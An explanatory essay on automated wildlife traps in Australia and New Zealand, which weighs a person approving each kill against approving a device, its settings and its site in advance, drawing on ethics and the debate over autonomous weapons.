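# Should a person approve each kill by an automated wildlife trap, or approve the trap in advance?

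## How automated traps and robots kill, and where a person can decide

An automated wildlife trap detects an animal with sensors or a camera, compares the readings with a description of the target species, and kills the animal if they match, without a person having to be there. Most of these devices are fixed beside a track or on a tree trunk, but engineers have also built mobile robots that work the same way. Conservation programmes in Australia and New Zealand use automated traps and robots against cats, foxes, rats, stoats and possums. Some people think a person should approve every kill, while others think it is enough to approve the device, its settings and its area beforehand. Both views apply to programmes that have already decided to kill these animals, and whether anyone should is a separate dispute.

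### Why programmes kill predators, and on what scale

Ships and settlers carried cats, rats, stoats and possums to places where the native animals had few defences against them. Bush Heritage Australia's *AI-Powered Innovation Targets Feral Cats to Protect Threatened Native Wildlife* reports that feral cats kill over 1.5 billion native animals a year in Australia, and links cats to the extinction of 27 species. In *The bush turkey among the cats* (2025), the anthropologist Mardi Reardon-Smith gives a figure of 2.5 billion, which seems to include animals killed by strays and pets. New Zealand's Predator Free 2050 goal is to remove every rat, stoat, ferret, weasel and possum from the country by 2050 (RNZ, *NZ innovators using artificial intelligence traps in conservation fight against pests*, 2025).

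Most of the work of running spring traps is walking to check them. The eradication project on Waiheke Island has around 1,800 DOC 200 spring traps, and staff visit the network at least every fortnight, according to Predator Free NZ's *Can AI help catch the last stoat?*. That comes to roughly 47,000 trap checks a year. The Department of Conservation's *New service makes remote trap monitoring more affordable* (2026) notes that most checks of this kind find the trap unsprung. The stoats still alive on Waiheke are the ones that have walked past a wooden box trap without going in.

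An ordinary spring trap also kills with no one present, and it goes off for any animal that gets in and puts enough weight on the trigger. A classifier is software that sorts images or sensor readings into categories, usually with a score for how well each category fits. Adding one to a trap makes the kill depend on what the animal appears to be, so the designer no longer has to keep other species out with a narrow entrance.

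### The Felixer

The Felixer is an Australian machine about the size of a packing crate. It sprays poison gel onto the fur of a passing cat or fox from up to four metres away, and the animal swallows the poison when it grooms itself. The poison, 1080, occurs naturally in some Australian plants, and much of the native wildlife tolerates it far better than cats do.

The early Felixer models used laser sensors, not image recognition, to identify cats. Katherine Moseby, one of the researchers who tested the machine, explains the rule in simplified form in *Felixer, the grooming trap, works to control feral cats* (2020). A cat trips the two middle sensors but not the top or bottom ones. *Target Specificity of the Felixer Grooming “Trap”* (Read, Bowden and colleagues, 2019) gives the full rule, which has five parts.

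1. The animal must break both middle beams at once. This takes a body more than 250 mm long and more than 230 mm high, so a rat or a small marsupial passes underneath.
2. It must not break the top beam, at 460 mm, which rules out people and standing kangaroos. Nor may it set off the bottom one, which is there for koalas, wombats and brushtail possums. These are about as big as a cat but walk on shorter legs.
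3. The timing must fit a cat's walk. Most cats and foxes took between 250 and 600 milliseconds to get from the first middle beam to the second, and kangaroos and wallabies were typically slower or faster.
4. The animal must be side-on. If one middle beam meets it more than 300 mm closer than the other does, the machine holds fire, because the gel would not land squarely on the flank.
5. After anything breaks the top beam, the machine shuts down for a set period, nominally 60 seconds, in case a tall animal then crouches.

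The whole check takes 150 milliseconds, the trigger takes less than 40 more, and the gel leaves at 60 metres a second. At the full range of four metres, the gel lands about a quarter of a second after the check begins. In that time, a cat walking at 5 km/h moves about 35 centimetres.

This rule is based on an animal's shape and gait, so species other than cats can meet it. Reardon-Smith describes it as a search for a "cat-like shape" moving in a "cat-like way", and reports that when rangers took the Felixer out of the desert into wetter country, it fired at koalas, bush turkeys, wallabies and lambs. In response, the makers added an AI camera. In newer units, the camera works together with the laser sensors, according to the Australian guidance page *Feral cat management tool*. The Australian Wildlife Conservancy, which helped to develop the camera, trains it on images of the species that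 live around each site.

A user can set the Felixer's targeting mode and choose whether it fires at all. *Felixer™ grooming trap trial, 2020–23* (Wayne, Chambers and colleagues, 2023) describes the two targeting modes on the laser-only model used in its trial in the forests of Western Australia. Conservative mode applies extra checks on height, speed and leg movement, so it lets more cats pass. Standard mode catches more cats but has a greater risk of a false firing, meaning that the device fires at a non-target (any animal, person or object other than the species it is there to kill). In photo-only mode, the machine records what it would have fired at but does not fire. Wayne and colleagues note that the same algorithms run whether or not the machine is live, so a photo-only record is a fair test of what it would fire at, though not of how animals behave once it starts spraying them.

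Pet owners can also protect a dog or cat from the Felixer by fitting the animal with a suitable Bluetooth tag, which switches the device off when the pet is nearby.

### The Multi-trap

The Multi-trap, from the New Zealand company Critter Solutions, kills rats, mice, stoats and their relatives, and possums. It has an open entrance and no mechanical trigger. A camera and other sensors monitor the space inside, and the trap goes off only after its software has identified a target species three separate times, each time with a confidence above a threshold set by the user, usually around 95%. The software also checks that the animal is standing where the blow will kill it humanely, which no spring trap can do. This takes a fraction of a second and needs no radio or phone connection. The trap then resets itself and can send its owner a picture of the kill, according to the company's announcement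 on Scoop, *Ground-breaking Automated Species-specific AI Traps Move Closer To Commercial Production*.

The 95% is the software's own score, and only a test on real animals can show how often a high score goes with the wrong species. The three readings are of the same animal in the same light, moments apart, so whatever caused an error in the first will probably still be there in the third. Three wrong readings in a row are therefore probably more common than the one in 8,000 cases expected if the classifier were wrong one time in twenty and each reading were independent. Repetition protects against one blurred frame, but much less against a real lookalike. Helen Blackie, the company's research lead, told RNZ that in Australia, where a version of the trap kills feral cats, a black possum can closely resemble a black cat.

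### The possum and rat trap from NZ Auto Traps

The third device, the AT520-AI, hangs on a tree and kills possums and rats that put their heads into it. Its classifier controls a safety catch. Jamie Gray of the *New Zealand Herald*, citing one of the trap's developers, reported that a proximity sensor detects movement, the camera takes a burst of images, the software classifies each one in about a twentieth of a second, and the trap arms only on a positive identification. The default threshold is 80%, according to Predator Free NZ's *Next-gen traps built for NZ’s toughest terrain*. If the software identifies a kea (a mountain parrot) or a weka (a flightless rail), both protected birds, it locks the whole trap for a set period.

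Arming and killing are separate steps, so in principle one animal could arm the trap and another could put its head in. The lockout reduces that risk for the birds on its list.

The 80% here and the 95% on the Multi-trap are not directly comparable, because they come from different classifiers and one trap requires three identifications before it fires. It is also not always clear who chose the number. RNZ's *Our Changing World* (2025) reported that Southern Lakes Sanctuary, a conservation group around Queenstown, had set its traps to 80% to be cautious, but 80% is also the trap's default setting.

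### Six points at which a person can decide

Between the drawing board and a dead animal there are several moments when a human being can say no.

1. Choosing the species. The factory cannot settle this, since New Zealand is trying to eradicate the brushtail possum and Australia protects it. Users of the Multi-trap can narrow the list further, to stoats only, for example.

2. Approving the device. A regulator or a land agency does this for a whole model, as New Zealand's conservation department did in December 2024 when it allowed the AI version of the NZ Auto Traps device into kea habitat.

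3. Setting the threshold or mode. Often this falls to the user, but an authority can take the choice away. Pedler, Read and colleagues (2024), in *Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps*, ran Felixers for 30 months in Sturt National Park in New South Wales, and for the first 24 the state parks service allowed them conservative mode only.

4. Choosing the site, and deciding when to go live there. Reardon-Smith watched a ranger in the Queensland rainforest drag a shovel over the earth until the ground was flat enough for the lasers. Wayne and colleagues moved one Felixer away from a spot that was busy with woylies, a small endangered marsupial, before they loaded any poison. Siting can also make up for something the sensors cannot do. No arrangement of laser beams distinguishes a feral cat from somebody's pet, so Read and colleagues kept their machines at least five kilometres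 from any house. Australian guidance then requires at least two weeks in photo-only mode before anyone loads a cartridge, and Reardon-Smith found that practitioners generally wait several months.

5. Approving the single kill. A person looks at this animal, or at a picture of it, and says yes or no. With the Felixer the answer would have to come before the gel leaves the machine, because there is no calling it back: the collared cats that died in Sturt National Park were on average over 400 metres away by the time they stopped moving, hours later.

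6. Reviewing the record. The Felixer photographs whatever crosses its beams, which gave Pedler and colleagues 17,425 pictures to go through. Southern Lakes Sanctuary's traps send a daily report with photographs of their visitors. Review comes too late for the animal in the picture, but it can lead someone to tighten a setting, move a trap or switch it off.

### The two arrangements

Per-kill confirmation requires a person to approve each kill before it happens, which makes the fifth point compulsory. It comes in two forms.

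One option is for a person to approve each firing remotely. The trap sends a picture and fires only if the person who looks at it agrees. None of the three devices above works like this, and the Multi-trap can run with no connection to anyone. Much of the equipment exists, though. The Southern Lakes traps already send photographs over a radio network, and the sanctuary's technical adviser, Philip Green, can fire one remotely. He sets off an empty trap to draw local cats towards a cage, because they have learned that the sound of a possum trap means food. But remote approval has no way to keep the animal in place while the person decides.

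In the other form, a live-capture trap holds the animal unharmed, or nearly so, until a person comes to kill or release it. Trappers have long used cages this way, and newer versions add software that identifies the species and an alert. The Humane Animal Net Device, which Bush Heritage Australia developed with two partners, drops a soft net when its camera identifies a feral cat and then notifies a phone app by satellite or 5G. It caught its first cat in June 2025. Stookey and Yorks describe a similar trap from Wild Vision Systems that identifies a target, closes its doors and sends an image to a manager, who chooses between retrieval and release. Software still selects which animals to catch in these traps, but if it picks the wrong species, the result is a frightened bandicoot in a net, which a person can release. Someone does have to come to the trap. The Department of Conservation's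 *Predator Free 2050 science and innovation* lists a system that locks cage traps remotely when staff cannot get to them, so that no animal is left in one unattended.

Under policy-level authorization, a person approves a device, its settings, its target species and its area in advance, and the device then kills without further approval. The Felixer, the Multi-trap and the AT520-AI all work this way, and every spring trap on Waiheke does too, in a cruder way. People still decide at the first four points and can review the record at the sixth, and Reardon-Smith's rangers found their Felixers far from "set and forget". Supporters of per-kill confirmation want all of that, and they also want a person to decide at the fifth point.

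An advance approval also has to specify exactly what it covers, because the devices change. Pedler and colleagues began with laser-only Felixers and finished with some that had an AI camera, and the manufacturer upgraded the firmware 11 times during that time.

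## The case for a person approving each kill

People who want a person to approve each kill can give four reasons. A person may notice something relevant about an animal that its species alone doesn't reveal. Only someone who can weigh the seriousness of a death should decide to cause it. Having to approve every death slows the killing and keeps people aware of the harm. And a person who refuses one wrong kill can stop a faulty device from repeating the error. Most writers who made these arguments were discussing weapons that kill people, so the strength of the arguments here depends largely on whether they also apply to animals such as stoats.

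### What a species label leaves out

Someone who fully supports killing feral cats could still want to know more about an animal than its species. The cat might belong to somebody, or have kittens nearby that will starve without it. It might also be half turned away, so that the blow or the gel hits the wrong spot.

*Killing Kindly* (Katie Kung, 2026) describes fieldwork with New Zealand conservation workers in early 2025. One of them, an independent trapper and trap inventor whom Kung calls Ned, adopted a litter of kittens as pets after a trap killed their mother. He also befriended a possum that had survived the traplines on his land. Kung reports that Ned sees each predator as an individual, and that he spares some, kills some and mourns some. Of the working trappers in the essay, he comes closest to the view that a person should approve each kill, although nobody approved the kill that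 orphaned his kittens.

Engineers can build some of these facts into the device, as they did with the Multi-trap's position check and the Felixer's pet tags. Each addition weakens the case for asking a person, but it cannot cover a situation that nobody foresaw. The philosopher of technology Peter Asaro argues in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) that any legal rule, however careful, is incomplete, and that somebody has to judge whether it fits the case at hand.

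A night photograph from one angle could show a collar, but probably not that a cat is nursing. Someone standing over a cage can see both and can take a minute to look. So the argument supports live-capture traps more than remote approval from a picture.

Knowing more about a trapped cat will also only occasionally change whether the ranger kills it. A pet goes home, but most programmes would still want a nursing feral cat dead, because if released she would carry on hunting, with a litter to feed. The ranger can, however, look for her kittens.

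### The argument as Asaro and Human Rights Watch made it about weapons

Asaro writes about any weapon system that can select a target and start using lethal force without a specific, deliberate human decision. He separates the question of whether a machine could make such decisions well enough, which testing might settle, from the question of whether a machine ought to make them at all.

Asaro answers no to the moral question. The laws of war require a soldier to judge who is a legitimate target and whether the harm to civilians is out of proportion, and he argues that no sorting rule can do this. For example, Red Cross guidance sets three tests for whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting: how serious the harm from the civilian's act is, whether the act causes it directly, and whether the civilian did it to support one side against the other. Each test requires an understanding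 of the whole situation. His other main reason is due process, which he describes as the right to question a rule, to question whether it fits the circumstances, and to appeal to human understanding. He concludes that no level of performance would make a machine an acceptable replacement, and that every use of lethal force needs an "informed and considered human decision".

He also requires the person to have time to deliberate, suitable training, enough information, and responsibility for the result. He would not accept approval from someone who sits at a screen and presses a button for each target on a list, since that person may be "no better than an automaton".

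Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) bases its objection to autonomous weapons partly on human dignity. On this view, even a weapon that never hit the wrong person would be unacceptable because of how the decision to kill is made. A machine, it argues, cannot value a life, has no compassion to restrain it, and reduces the person it kills to data points. The organisation draws on Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, who wrote in 2013 that a human being somewhere has to decide to use lethal force and take responsibility for each life lost. The appeal to dignity is contested even when the targets are people. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, names Birnbacher and Pop among its critics.

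### Whether it carries over to animals

Much of Asaro's case depends on how hard it is to tell who is a legitimate target in war, a difficulty that mostly disappears with traps. A stoat on Waiheke is a target because of its species, so nobody has to interpret its conduct or intentions. Sorting by species is very close to the simple rule that Asaro says war cannot have. Cats are the main exception, because whether a cat is owned or feral depends on its relations with people.

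The claim that a life has weight, and that whoever ends it should be able to feel that weight, might still carry over. Whether it applies to a cat or a rat depends on what people owe to animals. *Ethical arguments that support intentional animal killing*, a 2025 review, sets out positions for and against killing animals under eight ethical theories. Three kinds of answer to that question matter here.

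The strong form of the animal rights view gives no reason to have a person approve each kill. If an animal has a right to life, killing a cat wrongs it equally whether a ranger pressed a button or a laser beam triggered the gel. Someone who holds this view should oppose the whole programme, whichever approval procedure it uses.

The review describes a weaker form, the miniride principle, which permits killing some animals to save many others when all of them would suffer equal harm. Killing is then an exception to a right, and somebody ought to check that the exception applies. That depends mostly on facts about populations, such as how many cats there are and how fast the native animals are disappearing. An agency can investigate these facts before it sets any traps, but a ranger can't establish them by looking at one cat. A defender of per-kill confirmation could reply that rights belong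 to individuals, so the exception has to apply to each cat and not just to cats in general. That seems a fair reading, and it is probably the best way to get from Asaro's argument to a rule about traps. But at a well-chosen site, the check would give the same answer for nearly every cat.

Asaro holds that no level of performance could justify handing the decision to kill to a machine. Someone who thinks only welfare counts has no reason to agree, so on that view his argument does not carry over to traps. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* notes that some of the strictest interpretations of human control over weapons rest on deontological arguments, which appeal to duties rather than results. Without those duties, having a person approve each kill is worthwhile if it prevents more suffering than it causes.

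Requiring a person to approve each kill can easily cause suffering. Suppose a live-capture trap catches 100 animals and three of them are non-targets. The person who checks the trap saves those three, but the other 97 spend hours in a cage before they die anyway. People could reasonably disagree about whether that is worth it, and the answer depends on how long the animals wait, how frightened they are, and whether the person turns up. A former volunteer at a private sanctuary told Kung about a magpie left without food or water in a live-capture trap that nobody had checked for days. Somebody eventually shot it, and a quick mechanical death would have been kinder.

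The last answer is that whoever kills an animal should do it with care. Theories of care can be quite permissive about wildlife. In the review's version, people have strong obligations to animals they have a caring relationship with, such as pets and livestock, and nobody has that relationship with all animals. Kung instead uses "care" to describe how someone kills. Simon, one of the trappers in the essay, works for a conservation organisation. Whenever he has to kill a live animal, he says a short prayer that it will return as a native species. His colleagues do not know about the prayers. He uses the stoats he kills to scent his traps, and gives feral pigs to local Māori communities.

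The weapons argument applies best here, because Heyns's demand also concerns what goes on in the mind of the person who kills. But care does not obviously require approving each kill beforehand. Ned mourned and took in the kittens after the trap had killed. Simon's prayer does depend on having a live animal in front of him, which favours live-capture traps but does little to support approving kills from photographs.

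Human Rights Watch itself treats human targets as a special case. It calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on any that operate without meaningful human control. Other autonomous weapons would need operators who understand them and can intervene, and limits on where and for how long they operate and what types of target they attack. These limits closely resemble approving a system in advance.

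### Hunters and trappers already work under general permissions

In ordinary hunting, a person already approves each kill. A hunter's licence covers certain species in a certain area and season, but the hunter still looks at a particular deer and decides to shoot it. A machine that fires by itself skips that decision, which weakens the common argument that traps don't need approval for each kill because hunters need only a licence.

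But the Felixer is very similar to a spring trap. Asaro counts "mines and other victim-activated traps" among the precursors of autonomous weapons, so anyone who applies his principle to the Felixer should also apply it to the spring traps on Waiheke. Some people would accept that and object to every kill trap, but then their objection has little to do with AI.

Others would keep spring traps and require approval only for the new machines, but they need to point to a relevant difference. One possible difference is that a spring trap does not select anything. The trapper understands how this simple mechanism behaves, and so remains responsible. A classifier takes over part of the judgement, and its errors can surprise the person who set it. This difference is real, but it leads to the awkward result that a trap designed to spare other species faces a stricter rule than one that is not.

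### Whether approving deaths keeps their cost in view

If a person has to approve every death, someone must spend time on each animal, and the programme cannot kill faster than people approve. Supporters see this constraint as useful. Asaro worries that autonomous weapons make going to war politically easier, and so more likely. A trap that needs no visits and no decisions could make it easier to extend a killing programme to new places and species. Kung notes that New Zealand recently added feral cats to the animals it wants to eradicate by 2050. People made that choice openly, and automated traps may have played no part in it, but it shows that a target list can grow.

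Another argument concerns the effect on the people who do the killing. In the debate on weapons, *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous killing dehumanises those who carry it out as well as those who die, and that official authorisation and routine make this worse. Kung makes a milder argument about trappers, that kindness works against the moral certainty that makes killing routine.

An experiment with ladybirds bears on whether approving a kill by tapping a screen would trouble anyone's conscience. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* describes how the psychologist Abraham Rutchick and his colleagues showed 317 students a machine that appeared to grind up insects. Each student received ten ladybirds in clear capsules and was told to kill at least two, but could kill all ten. Some sat two feet from the machine. The rest operated it from another room by video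 link, and half of these believed it was on the other side of the country. The machine was a fake, and no ladybirds died.

The students in the same room killed fewer ladybirds than the students on the video link. Among the remote students, believing that the machine was far away made no significant difference, so being present mattered more than distance. CSUN, the Californian university where Rutchick works, adds that the students who killed more reported fewer negative emotions about it. Killing may have dulled their feelings, or people who felt less to begin with may have killed more.

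This is discouraging for remote approval of trap kills. But every student in the experiment, including those on the video link, had to choose each death, and there was no comparison group whose machine killed without their approval. The result therefore suggests that people show less restraint when they decide remotely than when they decide beside the animal, but it does not show that deciding remotely removes all restraint.

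Being there doesn't guarantee that people will dwell on the killing either. At the private sanctuary where Kung did part of the fieldwork, most of the volunteers were young tourists whose work included handling dead animals. They threw rocks at possums in trees and joked about roadkill, and a "Kill Book" in the lunchroom kept the daily tally. The owner, whom Kung calls Oliver, admitted in private that there were no easy answers, but he kept his doubts from the volunteers because he needed them to service the traplines. The volunteers saw dead animals every day and had learned not to dwell on them. Simon and Ned saw similar things and responded with prayer and grief. The effect of a confirmation rule on the conscience probably depends more on the people deciding on each kill, and on what their organisation encourages, than on the rule.

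### Stopping a fault before it repeats

A trapper who misjudges one animal may well judge the next one correctly, but software tends to repeat its mistakes. If a classifier mistakes a young weka for a rat because of its size and colour, it will probably do the same with the next young weka, and so will every other trap running the same version. Asaro quotes Paul Scharre, then a policymaker in the US defence department, who says the complexity of software makes it difficult to foresee every glitch that will appear once a system is in use. The Felixer's false firings outside the desert are an example, and each firmware upgrade could introduce a new fault after the trap is approved.

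After a DOC 200 spring trap kills an animal, it stays sprung until somebody resets it, so it can make only one mistake per visit. A trap that resets itself can repeat a mistake. Suppose its software mistakes a protected bird for a pest, and one such bird enters every night. If staff check the record once a fortnight, 14 birds die before anyone finds out. If they check every morning, one or perhaps two die. If a person has to approve each kill and recognises the bird, none die, and the refusal is also the first warning of a fault in the software.

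Human Rights Watch makes this argument about weapons, warning that operators who do not understand a system's choices may be unable to correct its errors before it applies force. Of the four arguments, this one relies least on moral philosophy, because a person who does not care about the moral standing of cats and only wants to avoid killing weka can accept it in full.

Most of the benefit in the example comes from looking often, though, and a daily review gets nearly all of it. Approving each kill would also save the first bird, which is a small gain for a common species but could be worth a lot of effort for one with a few dozen animals left. The argument also assumes that the person spots the error, which people do not always do. And approval can only catch false firings. If a fault makes the trap fail to respond to the stoats it is there to kill, the person receives no picture to review.

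### What writers on robots and animals ask for

Little has been written directly about machines and wild animals. According to Robophilosophy's *AI Ethics and Animals*, the philosopher Peter Singer and Yip Fai Tse went through hundreds of papers on AI ethics for a 2022 article and found four that dealt in a general way with AI's effects on animals. The work closest to the subject of traps is by Aimee van Wynsberghe, Justin Donhauser and a later co-author, who write about environmental robots, and by the machine ethicist Oliver Bendel. Van Wynsberghe and Donhauser don't call for a person to confirm each kill in their founding paper, and neither does Bendel in his work on animal-friendly machines. With so few papers, this is weak evidence against the idea, and it may only mean that nobody had considered it.

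Van Wynsberghe and Donhauser (2017), in *The Dawning of the Ethics of Environmental Robots*, define robots as technologies that autonomously carry out specified jobs on command, which puts the human decision at the start. Their leading example of a robot that takes over a role in an ecosystem, such as that of a predator, is the COTSbot, an underwater robot from Queensland University of Technology that finds crown-of-thorns starfish by visual recognition and injects them with a toxin. It does to starfish roughly what the Felixer does to cats, and they do not object to its killing without approval.

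Van Wynsberghe and Donhauser ask who is responsible for what. They argue that designers and users should work together to reduce the risks, and that if an ecosystem comes to depend on a robot, its users may have to maintain it indefinitely. They worry that machines combining computers with living systems might learn so much that they "no longer need humans in the loop for decision-making". They see this as a danger of losing control over a whole system, and draw no rule from it about individual acts. They say they want to start a debate, not settle one. *Steps Toward an Ethics of Environmental Robotics* (Donhauser, van Wynsberghe and Bearden, 2020) develops the same classification into a list of ethical questions, with new forms of human dependence on robots as part of the background.

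Bendel noticed early that machines would encounter animals without human supervision. His *Considerations about the relationship between animal and machine ethics* (2013) mentions animal traps as a possible subject for the ethics of technology and describes a drone that shoots an animal after mistaking it for a person. Robophilosophy's *How to Treat Animals* reports his general rule that autonomous machines should not disturb, frighten, injure or kill animals. Taken literally, this rule prohibits the Felixer even if a person approves each shot.

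Bendel (2017) is more flexible in his design work. *LADYBIRD* describes a planned robot vacuum cleaner that recognises ladybirds, stops in front of them and, if necessary, tells its owner, who can then carry the insect outside. He also considers a version that would collect ladybirds in a separate container for the owner to release, making it a small live-capture trap, though the insects might get hurt. The owner can have the machine modified to suck up spiders, which it then does without asking, so the owner is told about animals the machine spares but not about those it kills.

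Bendel defends this by saying that in a household the residents' morality is what counts, and that the robot does what its owner would have done. An owner can reasonably decide alone about spiders on the living-room floor. Decisions about feral cats on public land are harder, because the land agency, the neighbours and the owners of roaming pets may all want different settings.

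## The case for approving the device, its settings and its area in advance

Approving a trap in advance gives the land agency, the neighbours and the owners of roaming pets a say in whether a machine should stand on a particular track, what it may fire at and how certain its identification must be before it fires, since they can't all be consulted about each animal. Supporters of policy-level authorization think human judgement does most good at this earlier stage. They add that people can measure a machine's behaviour before arming it, and that the law already allows baits and spring traps to be approved in advance. They can also draw on a philosophical account of control under which a person can control a death without approving it individually.

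### What people can settle beforehand

Wayne and colleagues wanted at least 100 records of a Felixer encountering a numbat, an endangered marsupial, before they armed any of the machines in the forests of Western Australia. Collecting these in the wild would have taken too long, so they took a machine to Perth Zoo and collected 793 records of captive numbats. They also looked up how well the local species tolerate the poison. A person approving each kill from a photograph on a phone would not have time to do this work before the cat walked out of range.

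Choosing a setting also means weighing the deaths of animals that untargeted cats go on to kill. In the same trial, armed machines in standard mode targeted 42% of the cats they detected, compared with 31% in conservative mode. But standard mode also mistook 28 native animals for targets, while conservative mode mistook one, on a similar number of detections. Somebody has to decide whether targeting more cats justifies the extra false firings, given that an adult of any of the four native species involved should survive a single dose. A person approving each kill sees the animal in front of the machine, but is not asked about the cats it let past or the animals those cats went on to eat.

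Some facts about an individual animal are also easier to handle with a general rule. *Feral cat management tool* tells users not to arm a Felixer during the dingo whelping season in places where dingoes are protected, presumably because a poisoned mother would leave pups behind. This rule covers every nursing dingo without anyone having to notice that she is nursing. But it can't cover situations its writers never thought of, so Asaro's point about incomplete rules still stands.

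An early warning also gives neighbours time to act. In New South Wales, the Environment Protection Authority's *Pesticide Control (1080 Felixer Cartridge) Order 2022* requires anyone running a Felixer to give at least 72 hours' notice to every landholder whose boundary lies within a kilometre. The notice must advise them to keep pets away, and the user must repeat it every six months. *Factors affecting the use of feral cat control tools*, by Robley, Woodford and colleagues, lists a cultural heritage approval among the permissions for their trials in Victoria. That approval depends on the land, so looking at the animal doesn't help to decide it.

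### Counting mistakes and changing settings

Software repeats its mistakes, which is a good reason to worry about it but also makes the mistakes easier to find. Pedler and colleagues went through the photographs from Sturt National Park and found that every kangaroo a Felixer fired at was moving slowly on all fours and so set off both side sensors. Someone reading the whole record can see this pattern and change the mode, move the machine or tell the manufacturer, while someone refusing kills one at a time might save each kangaroo and never notice it.

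A correction can then reach other machines too. Felixer users upload their records to one Australia-wide database, and the manufacturer revised the firmware partly in response to results from trial sites around the country. When a ranger refuses a kill by phone, other machines remain just as likely to make the same mistake unless someone also changes the software.

The New South Wales parks service restricted the trap to conservative mode for 24 months as a kind of probation, then lifted the restriction for the last six months of the Sturt trial. The trap fired at kangaroos more than five times as often per pass in standard mode, so the restriction had been preventing some of those firings. Based on this count, an agency could reasonably decide either to keep the restriction or to lift it.

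All this assumes that the trap is later used in conditions like those of the test. If the animals, the ground or the software change afterwards, the count no longer reflects current conditions.

### Baits, spring traps and hunters

Most of the killing that Australian law allows for conservation is already done under general permission. In the forests where Wayne and colleagues ran their trial, the state drops 1080 fox baits from aircraft three or four times a year. Nobody approves each killing, and the bait cannot distinguish foxes from other animals. The label on PIRSA's *Eradicat 1080 Feral Cat Bait* restricts its use to feral cats, authorised users and four named states and territories. Western Australia's conservation department, the DBCA, adds compulsory training and requires a research permit for projects outside the label, such as baiting in parts of the northern quoll's habitat.

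The Felixer delivers the same poison as the baits, under much the same kind of rules, but it first checks what is in front of it. As with spring traps, a rule that covered only the newer device would be stricter on the more selective one. Opponents of 1080 can reply that the baits are wrong too, and a legal precedent doesn't refute that. It shows only that requiring approval for each kill would be new.

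Shooting is a weaker precedent because the shooter still picks out each cat. NAILSMA's *Baiting and Shooting Feral Cats* lists the conditions as a firearms licence, permits for the land and a method that avoids unnecessary harm.

In New Zealand, the National Animal Welfare Advisory Committee publishes a standard for how quickly a kill trap must knock an animal out, and a trap design earns a grade in tests on a sample of animals. Predator Free NZ reports that the Multi-trap has reached Class A, the top grade. The grade applies to the design, so a trapper who buys the trap relies on tests that somebody else ran.

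A welfare grade covers how an animal dies, not whether the software chose the right animal, so a Multi-trap would still be Class A if its user lowered the confidence threshold from 95% to 60%. A spring trap kills in the same way for as long as its steel holds up, but the Multi-trap relies on software to check that the animal is standing in the right place. A software update could therefore change how humanely the trap kills, as well as what it kills. The Waiheke project sensibly ran its Multi-traps for several months in a mode that only collected data, to train the software to recognise the local weka.

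### Tracking and tracing

Precedent and convenience would not persuade someone who thinks a person must control every killing. The best reply to that person comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where governments and campaigners agreed on the phrase "meaningful human control" before anyone had a detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to provide one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

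Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. On that theory, people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone overcome by a severe phobia fails the first test because even a strong reason to act won't move them, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which people act, and turn the two tests into two conditions on the machine and the people around it.

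The first condition is tracking. The system has to respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. It has to get the right answer today, and it has to behave differently if those facts are different. One example of failure is a classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did this very well, but most of the wolves had been photographed in snow and the software was relying on the snow, so it would have labelled a husky in a snowy field a wolf.

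The laser-only Felixer had a similar weakness, which became clear when rangers moved it from the desert to wetter country. The same machine can satisfy the tracking condition in one place and fail it in another, so whoever approves the machine must also approve the place. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept restricting where a machine operates as a proper form of control. In their example, people could keep a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists under control by giving it a separate lane. Keeping Felixers far from houses protects pet cats in the same way.

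The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but we still hold the driver responsible because the crash traces back to an earlier choice to drink before driving.

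Because of tracing, the account doesn't require a person to approve each act. A person can exercise control earlier and from further away, as long as they knew what they were setting in motion. Asaro and others hold that somebody must make a "near-time decision" to begin each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree, siding with Roorda, who argues that commanders can keep control of a weapon by planning its use properly. But they agree with Asaro that having someone there to press a button isn't enough.

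This is stricter than it sounds. They fault Roorda for assuming that existing military procedures are good enough, since a commander may follow every step and still not understand the machine. They also conclude that the weapons of their day would fail the tracking condition if they attacked unsupervised in an unpredictable environment, because those weapons couldn't tell a civilian from a civilian who had joined the fighting. A trap's task is easier. The land agency wants to kill feral cats without harming native animals, pets or people, and a trap with suitable sensors in a suitable place can respond to most of those aims.

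Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account allows the relevant reasons to be those of a designer, a legislator or a policy-maker, and they need not include the operator's. It leaves open which reasons are relevant, and they accept that people who agree on the condition may still disagree about whether a given system meets it. Ned, the trapper who befriended a possum, had a reason to spare it that no Felixer or Multi-trap could respond to. If reasons like his are relevant, every automated trap fails the condition. If the relevant reasons are the agency's, about species and places, a well-sited trap can meet it. The two sides could therefore agree on everything else about control and still disagree about which reasons are relevant.

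### The Felixer's approvals, one after another

During its trials, the Felixer ran under a research permit from the national pesticide regulator, the Australian Pesticides and Veterinary Medicines Authority (APVMA). In its first order on the device, the NSW EPA (2020) tied use of the poison cartridges to that permit. Pedler and colleagues also needed approval from their university's animal ethics committee, a state scientific licence and a risk assessment from the parks service, which was the source of the condition about conservative mode. Wayne and colleagues worked under the same national permit, with their own ethics approval, a permit from the state health department and a poison risk assessment. Three team members each held a numbered personal authority to possess and use 1080.

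Full registration followed on 22 February 2023, according to the official notice in the APVMA's *Commonwealth of Australia Gazette* (2023). Pedler and colleagues date it to late 2022. That date may come from the New South Wales order, which appeared on 23 December 2022 and covered cartridges with either a permit or a registration.

The notice registers a cartridge of poison gel for the "targeted and automated control of feral cats". It mentions the software only in passing, saying that the dose fires automatically "when a target animal is detected". The approval with the widest reach is therefore mainly an approval of the poison, as one would expect from a chemicals regulator. The manufacturer and whoever assesses each site are left to judge what counts as a target.

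The states regulate the rest, and their rules differ. In New South Wales, a qualified officer must assess the risk at each location before handing over any cartridges. The landholder must consent in writing, and the user must complete the Felixer training course and record every site. A breach can cost an individual A$60,000 and a company A$120,000.

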